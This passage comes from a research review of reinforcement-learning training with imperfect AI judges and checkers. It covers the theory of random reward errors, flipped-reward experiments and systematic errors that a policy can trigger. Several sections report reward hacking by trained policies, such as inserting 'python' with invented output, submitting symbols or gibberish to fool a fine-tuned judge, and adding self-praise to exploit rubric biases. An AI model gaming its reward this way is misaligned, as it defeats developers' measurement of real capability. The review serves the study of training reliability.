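To get from this gap to a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues describe the policy by one parameter, the log-odds of a bad response. The direction term for this parameter is $1-p$ for a bad response and $-p$ for a good one. Weighting each by its probability and its average advantage gives an average step of $-\alpha\, p(1-p)\, J/s$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

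$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\alpha\, \frac{J}{s}\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

with $t$ counting training steps. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, which leaves three regimes. If $J$ is above zero, $p$ falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If $J$ is zero, there is no average movement, although the luck of each batch can still make the policy wander. If $J$ is below zero, $p$ rises towards 1 and training destroys the ability it should have improved.

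The condition $J > 0$ is easy to meet. A judge that misclassifies 40 percent of good responses and 40 percent of bad ones still has a $J$ of 0.2. The language-model verifier tested on MATH-500 has a $J$ of about 0.50, so it would easily meet the condition if its errors were random.

The result still holds when a policy has many ways to be right or wrong, as real policies do, rather than one of each. Rad and colleagues group responses into recurring approaches and find that having many approaches multiplies the learning speed by a positive factor, which is smaller when the probability is spread over more of them. PPO-style clipping does not change the equation to first order when steps are small. A KL penalty does change the endpoint, because it keeps the policy from reaching zero errors. If the policy never produces a good response to a prompt, no judge can help, because there is no good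 response to reinforce.

### Half speed at the midpoint, slower near the end

Suppose the judge mislabels 25 percent of successes and 25 percent of failures, and the policy fails half the time. Then $J = 0.5$, $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, so the gap in average advantage is 1. With a perfect judge, $s$ is also 0.5 but the gap is 2, so the policy learns half as fast with the noisy judge.

Rad and colleagues conclude that training with a judge with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. The factor is exactly two only at $p = 0.5$, because the standard deviation also depends on the errors. The table shows results for the same judge as the policy improves. Integrating the equation gives the last column.

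| Probability of a bad response | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, 25% errors each way | Relative speed | Relative number of steps to get here from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% | – |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.09 | 33% | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.15 | 11% | 4.9 |

With a perfect judge, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as the policy approaches mastery. Their standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the rare bad response. A judge that rejects a quarter of good responses keeps the standard deviation above 0.43, which prevents this magnification.

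This produces two different late-time rates. If the judge sometimes rejects good responses, the probability of a bad response eventually falls as

$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{f_-(1-f_-)}}{\alpha J}\cdot\frac{1}{t}$$

and if it never does, as

$$p \approx \frac{4}{\alpha^2 J}\cdot\frac{1}{t^2}$$

Taking ten times as many steps then cuts the remaining error tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. So as the target error shrinks, training with a judge that gives false negatives takes a growing multiple of the steps required with a perfect judge. Both reach zero error in the limit, but training with the imperfect judge may take too long for a developer who wants 99.9 percent reliability.

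### A test with flipped unit-test results

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They simulated a judge that makes errors by checking each program with unit tests, then flipping the results at chosen rates. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved at the first attempt. Before training, that share was 12.8 percent.

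| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicts the direction in every row. This is good evidence for the three regimes, especially because the run with uninformative rewards gained almost nothing.

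The evidence for an unchanged endpoint is weaker. After the same number of steps, training with the $J = 0.7$ judge had achieved 73 percent of the gain achieved with clean rewards, and training with the two $J = 0.3$ judges had achieved 40 and 23 percent. These results are consistent with either slower progress towards the same ceiling or steady progress towards a lower one. Rad and colleagues say that two passes through the data are too few to determine where the curves end.

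The speed in the last row also doesn't fit the equation. At the starting success rate, the equation predicts that a judge with $J = -0.1$ would make the policy worse at about a fifteenth of the speed at which a perfect judge would improve it. In the experiment, the policy lost more than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero whether or not they were heading towards a correct answer. That would add false negatives and lower $J$ further. If so, the errors did not stay random once the policy changed, even though they had been carefully randomized.

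### Flipping whole questions

The best-known demonstration that training can tolerate reward errors predates this theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, using a rule-based answer checker in place of the judge. They reversed the reward of every rollout for a chosen share of questions, so that wrong answers received 1 and right answers 0. With 40 percent of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. With 50 percent flipped, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

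A 40 percent flip rate means $J = 0.2$, so the expected push towards correct answers is a fifth as large as with clean rewards. The noisy run still finished within 4 points of the clean run after 150 steps, which is better than the theory would suggest. One possible reason is that most of the improvement didn't depend on learning which answers were correct.

In their next experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent, then fell as the policy began to reconsider its answers endlessly and ran out of space. The researchers conclude that the model had acquired most of the needed ability in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly brought out useful habits of reasoning. Because a reward that never checks the answer can raise accuracy by 65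 points, the 67-point gain with flipped rewards is weak evidence about how well the policy learns correctness from a poor judge.

Lv and colleagues also trained the same model on open-ended requests, using reward models with measured accuracies of 85, 75 and 65 percent. These were real learned scorers, though not generative judges. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests, and the policy trained with the best reward model had a net win rate of only 4 percent over the one trained with the 75-percent model. The policy trained with the 65-percent model did clearly worse. If that model's errors were balanced between the two kinds, its $J$ was about 0.3, which is well inside the range where random errors should only slow learning, but a reward model repeats the same mistakes every time.

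### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping them for individual responses would hardly count as noise and would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite with GRPO.

They trained on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and set the reward to the share of tests passed. They then flipped 10 percent of the test results in four patterns, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The table shows the best score on 90 held-out problems for Qwen3 8B and Zhipu AI's GLM4 9B. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

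| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test of one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four patterns shrink the expected reward gap between good and bad responses by the same factor, but their effects differ once GRPO normalizes the group. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. At a 10 percent flip rate, the average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its clean value, which is exact scaling by $J$.

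Individual flips also mix up the order of responses within the group and raise the standard deviation. In a pass/fail task where one response in 16 is bad, Rad and colleagues' formula gives a gap in average advantage of 4.13 with a clean judge. Flipping 10 percent of individual judgments reduces the gap to 2.24, or 54 percent of its clean value. The same error rate therefore shrinks the gap much more when errors affect responses separately. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so Lv and colleagues' assumption may have been more accurate in their own experiments.

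A judge that scores each response in a separate call is likely to make the kind of error that takes more samples to overcome. Its errors may also be correlated, because a confusing question can mislead it about every response at once, but it would then tend to accept or reject them all, and such a group produces no update. To reverse a whole group, the judge would have to accept every wrong response and reject every right one.

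The main result of Plesner and colleagues concerns whole-group flips. Over three to six runs per setting, Qwen3 8B finished within 1 point of its clean score of 0.890 at flip rates up to 20 percent, and 2 points below it at 30 percent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The peak score fell by 8 points at a flip rate of 40 percent and by 30 points at 50 percent, where it still exceeded the untrained model's 0.487. The researchers never flipped the penalty for leaving out the code block, so even those runs could learn the required format.

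### Two real judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with real AI judges. Each judge read the program and a test and predicted, at temperature 0, whether the program would pass. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the policy peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869, compared with 0.900 and 0.884 with clean rewards. With the much smaller Qwen3 4B as the judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

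The larger judge's results fit the view that moderate errors do little harm, but the smaller judge's do not. Random errors with a positive $J$ can delay improvement, but they cannot make the true reward fall steadily while the judge's reward climbs. Either the smaller judge's $J$ dropped below zero on the programs the policy had learned to write, or its errors depended on features of those programs and the policy moved towards those features. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but a smaller share of the 4B judge's acceptances were right.

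The comparison had only one run per judge, and each judge's error rates were measured on outputs from the policy trained with it, so the comparison can't identify which property of the smaller judge caused the damage. It does show that a result from injected errors need not carry over to a real judge on the same problems.

### False positives cost more than *J* predicts

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, two judges both had a $J$ of 0.3. Training with the one that rejected 70 percent of good programs produced a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for the one that accepted 70 percent of bad programs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with simulated errors. Averaged over six benchmarks and three runs, GRPO scored 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10 percent false negatives and 46.8 with 10 percent false positives.

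Rad and colleagues link the gap to their two late-time rates, but those rates imply a gap in the opposite direction. Error falls as 1/t² when there are no false negatives, so training with the judge that makes only false positives should eventually give the lower error.

The standard deviation early in training gives a better explanation. The policy initially failed 87 percent of the time. A judge that mostly errs by rejecting accepts few responses at that stage, so the rewards vary little and dividing by $s$ gives each success more weight. A judge that mostly errs by accepting rewards many failures, which raises the variance. If every problem had the average failure rate, the equation implies that learning would be 2.3 times as fast with the rejecting judge. With groups of eight, it would be only about 25 percent faster, because 73 percent of the rejecting judge's groups would contain no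 accepted response and so provide no learning signal.

By this account, false negatives rather than false positives become the more harmful error once the policy succeeds more than half the time. None of the experiments above tested this prediction. Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, but they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. Swapping the two rates then leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of the format penalty, so they could not tell which kind of error is more harmful.

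### Weaker models and fixed budgets

The clearest exception among the flipping experiments is Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in Lv and colleagues' setup when 30 percent of the questions were flipped. That gives a $J$ of 0.4, which should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reasoning ability and set the model aside because they consider it of little practical interest. But a developer can't always tell in advance whether a given model will learn or collapse on a given task.

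The equation for $p$ describes only the average path, not the variance around it. A smaller $J$ shrinks the average update, while the random part of each update stays about as large. A policy that rarely succeeds can then drift until it never succeeds, and then no reward can bring it back. Llama may also be fragile without noise. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, it peaked at 0.658 and fell to 0.505 by the end, and a run with 10 percent whole-group flips did about the same.

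Even where noise only delays learning, a model trained for a fixed number of steps ends with a lower score because training stops before it catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual rewards in runs of fixed length, with a KL penalty but without PPO-style clipping, and that scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping in a short follow-up recovered about 6 points, so the training setup accounts for part of the loss.

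### Why random rewards raised some scores

A reward decided by coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so on average the model should learn nothing from it. But in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers have since proposed three main explanations.

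Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Under PPO's 20 percent limit, a token with a probability of 50 percent can gain 10 percentage points in one round, while a token at 1 percent can gain only 0.2 percentage points. Even when rewards are random, this asymmetry could favour habits the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

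A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on newly made problems. In its tests, the Qwen base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, so some of the apparent learning may just be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

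In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither account is a complete explanation. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and find it too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, where contamination is a less likely cause. They explain the results by model strength, since a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, and so random training harms it less. This explains smaller losses better than it explains gains. They also note that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

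The fit between model and task also seems to matter. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was robust to random rewards on mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B was not, but both improved on some logic tasks that suited them.

The newest experiments separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it trains on. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. One came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the start of a stage with more mathematical data. In 16 paired runs, both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9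 and 13.7.

Since the two models received the same accidental rewards, the quality of the responses cannot explain the difference between them. Leaked answers are also an unlikely cause, because the test problems were synthetic arithmetic. Mao and colleagues think that random updates sometimes strengthen abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. The results varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint started at 13.5 percent and reached 80 percent in its best run on the earlier model's responses, but its average gain there was under 5 points. This spread looks more like drift with a few lucky runs than steady improvement, and the theory allows drift when $J$ is zero.

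The mechanism is still in dispute, but noisy-judge experiments need a comparison run with uninformative rewards, on the same model and the same test, whatever the explanation. If random rewards can produce almost three quarters of the clean gain on one model and one benchmark, a score close to the clean one there does not show that the judge was informative. Rad and colleagues included such a run, and it gained 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues' 50 percent run failed to learn, which also supports their result, although their phrase reward shows how much a model can gain on the benchmark without any check on its answers.

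Other signs of extreme tolerance also come from Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost the whole key was wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but generalized poorly. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Some supposedly wrong keys may also contain correct answers. In a blog post for the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), researchers report that a data set described as 100 percent incorrect contained many correct answers, and that training on answers that were actually wrong lowered accuracy by more than 9 percent.

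## The view that errors the policy can trigger decide the outcome

Random errors occur at fixed rates whatever the policy writes, but if a judge's errors depend on features of the response, their rates change as the policy changes. For example, a judge that approves any response containing a certain phrase makes few errors while the policy rarely uses the phrase, but accepts every response once the policy always uses it. On this view, the outcome of training depends on which wrong responses the judge rewards and whether the policy learns to produce them, and an error rate measured before training gives little information about either.

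Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They simulated judges by adding errors with known triggers to a perfect checker.

### Arithmetic with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check every answer, and training with a perfect checker raises the success rate from about 20 percent to about 90 percent, a large enough gain that damage from checker errors would be easy to see. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and each step used 256 rollouts, four for each of 64 new problems.

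They distinguish four outcomes. In an ideal run, the checker makes essentially no errors. In a delayed run, the true reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but stops short of that level, and in a collapse, it falls. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved on the first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6 percent and OLMo solved 16.2 percent.

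| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written with a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
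| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The random errors did much less damage than the errors the policy could trigger. But OLMo still ended 13.5 points below its clean result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, so calling that run "delayed" assumes it would have caught up later.

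Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant almost all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic. The policy cannot avoid the errors this way when a checker rejects every response to a certain kind of prompt, because training then has no response to reinforce.

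Plateaus occur because the reward saturates. By about step 50, the checker with the 10 percent tolerance accepted nearly every wrong answer. When every rollout in a group scores 1, the group produces no update, so the policy stops learning. The policy may still be able to do the task. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0 percent of problems at least once, compared with 91.0 percent for the model trained with a perfect checker, but the "python" model solved only 4.0 percent.

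### Why one keyword stalls training and another ruins it

Both keywords earn full reward, but the policy behaved differently with each. With "Certainly", it opened its response with the word and then did the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.05 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

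$$C(t) = \mathrm{mean}\big\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\big\}$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage computed from the true reward, and the mean covers all sampled responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average. For example, if the policy solves a prompt 20 percent of the time, the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. If responses with the trigger are right 30 percent of the time, the conditional advantage in a large group is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4, or +0.25. If they are right 15 percent of the time, it is about −0.13.

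To test whether this measure predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained model used each phrase in 5 to 15 percent of its responses. They describe four of the runs in detail:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
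| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", which appears in the prompt, the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

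Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that accuracy loss follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The four runs above do not fit that rule. The product for "let me verify" lies between that of the collapsed run and those of the two runs that plateaued, but its run ended with the highest reward.

A rare trigger phrase can fade even though the checker gives full reward to every response that contains it, probably because right answers without the phrase earn the same reward. If those answers are more common at first, they can come to make up most responses before the trigger spreads. Once nearly every response scores 1, adding the phrase no longer increases the reward.

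Results with triggers that work only some of the time fit this explanation. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80 percent of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen's true reward began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the policies did not exploit the error, and training was close to ideal. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger receives half the reward of a right answer on average, so using the trigger increases the expected reward only while the policy gets most answers wrong.

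Setting a judge's temperature to 0 can turn an error that it makes on some calls into one that it makes on every call. If the policy can trigger that error, the more repeatable judge may be more dangerous than one run at a higher temperature.

A training run can collapse even if its false positive rate was very low at the start. *J* doesn't predict the collapse either. The condition for collapse under random errors is a *J* below zero, and a checker that never rejects a right answer cannot have a negative *J*.

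The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not harm it. But with the "Certainly" error it plateaued lower than the base model did, and tolerance errors made it collapse unless the tolerance was as tight as 0.01 percent. Egashira and colleagues think the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding those did little to improve it. The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

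### A smaller error that does more harm

The tolerance experiment gives the clearest evidence against judging a checker by its error rate. The original faulty checker accepted answers within a fixed relative distance on either side of the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved this range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The new checkers accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so they started with a lower false positive rate, but the policies trained with them did worse, especially OLMo.

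The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A two-sided tolerance rewards errors in both directions equally, so the policy can stay centred on the right answer.

Some software used for training has similar tolerances. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers. One checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. For a reference of 10,000, that is a relative error of 0.01 percent.

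### Alternating with a true checker

Egashira and colleagues tried to repair the faulty runs by using the perfect checker on some steps. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were delayed instead. In the collapsing case, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent it.

Even when this method worked, the policy usually learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning rather than stop using it, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 1. After that, the policy learns only on steps that use the perfect checker, so a developer who uses it on every tenth step gets useful updates from only a tenth of the rollouts. The method also requires the true reward, which a developer who relies on an AI judge may not have.

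### Real judges in mathematics training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based checkers with AI judges. More than 99 percent of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules also rejected about 14 percent of right answers on average. They could reject 45°, for instance, when the answer key had π/4. To recover such answers, Huang and colleagues sent every rejected answer to a small language model, which compared it with the key.

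This worked well with an off-the-shelf judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared to 55.0 percent with the rules alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct judging. On answers that the rules had rejected, the share of right answers it recognized rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68 to 73 percent. But it worked less well as a judge in training. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's responses fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. The policy's accuracy averaged 55.6 percent at its best checkpoint and later collapsed. On a science benchmark, a policy trained with this judge scored 35.9 percent, slightly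 below the untrained model's 36.4 percent, while one trained with the rules alone scored 41.4 percent.

A real judge can therefore fail in the same way as the simulated checkers, even after its measured accuracy has improved. It is less clear why the policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf judge. In separate tests, that judge accepted meaningless symbols 23.6 percent of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned judge's 29.5 percent, and it accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned judge did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf judge, but the same base model learned to exploit the fine-tuned one.

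Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference either. On another set of training problems, a policy trained with a different fine-tuned judge that also writes out its reasoning scored 60.6 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the rules and 55.5 percent for the judge that failed. A third fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without written reasoning. It accepted almost none of the meaningless answers in the tests, and its reward during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

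Chance may decide whether a policy finds an error it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite papers, mainly about fooling judges, in which policies trained with real judges ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses. In one case, this happened in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed.

### Biases added to a rubric judge

A judge that scores open-ended writing against a rubric can have subtler weaknesses, such as a preference for a certain tone. These are hard to study because the true reward is unknown and several biases act at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one artificial bias at a time to a real judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward when it detected a chosen feature.

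Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with scores biased toward one of four features: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They used each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They recorded when exploitation began, defined as the step at which both the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the feature's frequency in high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

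They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds that a successful response contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful response. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful responses. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for its own task.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step | Benchmark score |
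|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit a bias when the feature that triggers it was less associated with success, which fits the finding that a trigger spreads more easily alongside good responses. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios and took the longest to appear, but it did the most damage, leaving both models well below their untrained scores of 31.7 and 42.8.

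The policy never exploited the tone bias in the instruction task or the format bias in the health task. Wang and colleagues think that these features were too rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them. In some settings, they repeated training with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and features with lower odds ratios still took longer to exploit. How fast a bias spread after discovery depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66 percent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 percent. The format bias also spread the most slowly.

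Rare triggers associated with failure faded in the arithmetic experiments, but here the policy eventually exploited self-praise. The form of the reward may explain the difference. In the arithmetic task, a right answer already earned the maximum reward of 1, so the trigger could not increase it. The rubric bonus is added to any score, so even a policy that meets every criterion can gain by praising itself. If so, a policy is more likely to eventually exploit biases in graded scores than biases in pass/fail verdicts.

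### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

An error can be systematic and harmful even when no single trigger works on every prompt. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) built an answer key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes and trained the same model on it. Every answer in the key was meant to be wrong, so they removed 16.4 percent of the entries, most of which were in fact right, leaving 12,769 problems. Their checker worked properly, but the faulty key made it reject right answers and accept one particular wrong answer to each problem, often one the model was already inclined to give.

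The resulting model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with the correct key, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The resulting model's average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with the correct key, because its own mistakes were easy to match.

The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. An error the policy can trigger spreads because one behavior earns the reward on every prompt. But matching a wrong answer key on one problem doesn't help the policy with the next, so the damage depends on the share of affected problems.

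Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with naturally occurring errors. In a data set for turning questions into database queries, they found that human annotators had made errors in 372 of the 600 examples they examined. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones. Neither experiment used an AI judge to supply the reward, but a judge that works out its own answer and makes the same mistakes as the policy would produce the same kind of error.

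### Errors the policy never finds

Those who think imperfect judges are good enough can reply that many systematic errors never affect training, because the policy doesn't find them or can't use them. The experiments with injected random errors cannot settle this. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not model persistent blind spots.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies blind spots already present in the unit tests for a popular set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with these tests as the reward and, for comparison, with about 100 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

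The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on held-out problems the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. The data ruled out an average gap larger than 0.75 points at 95 percent confidence. The share of false positives was flat from the first steps and did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. About half of the false positives were truly wrong programs, and the rest came from quirks in the two sets of tests. Two other small models gave similar results.

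The weak tests probably did so little harm for two reasons. An incorrect program that passes three tests on one problem won't help on another, so the policy had no general exploit to learn. And unlike Zhu and Kang's faulty key, the weak tests still rewarded correct programs.

Other results support the reply. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted any response within a certain length range. The policy mostly failed to learn to produce responses of that length, and training was only delayed. Policies also did not exploit two of the eight rubric biases or the off-the-shelf mathematics judge.

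But a policy that hasn't found an error by the end of a run may still find it later. Exploitation began after about 450 steps with the fine-tuned mathematics judge, and at steps 460 and 478 with self-praise. If those runs had stopped at step 400, all three judges would have looked safe. Zhang limits the conclusion about weak tests to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to the length of training tested.

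### What the survey of 58 studies concludes

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi largely agree with Egashira and colleagues. They conclude that the structure of an error determines whether training is delayed, plateaus or collapses, and that its rate determines how much is lost in each case. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually, as the faulty answer key did, or have little effect, as the weak tests did.

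This view resolves much of the apparent conflict between papers. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect checker good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, but the two groups studied different errors. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy's existing behavior affects whether it finds a trigger, and that training length and the KL penalty affect whether a delay becomes a permanent loss.

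The survey is not fully independent support for the view, because Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and used it to sort the other studies. Those studies differ so much in models and training budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the results, not the size.

This view also risks circular reasoning. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, but often the only evidence of this is that a policy has already done so. Calculating the conditional advantage could give a warning before training, but this requires knowing the trigger and the true reward, and a developer using an AI judge often knows neither. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

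## The view that a judge must separate responses as well as be accurate

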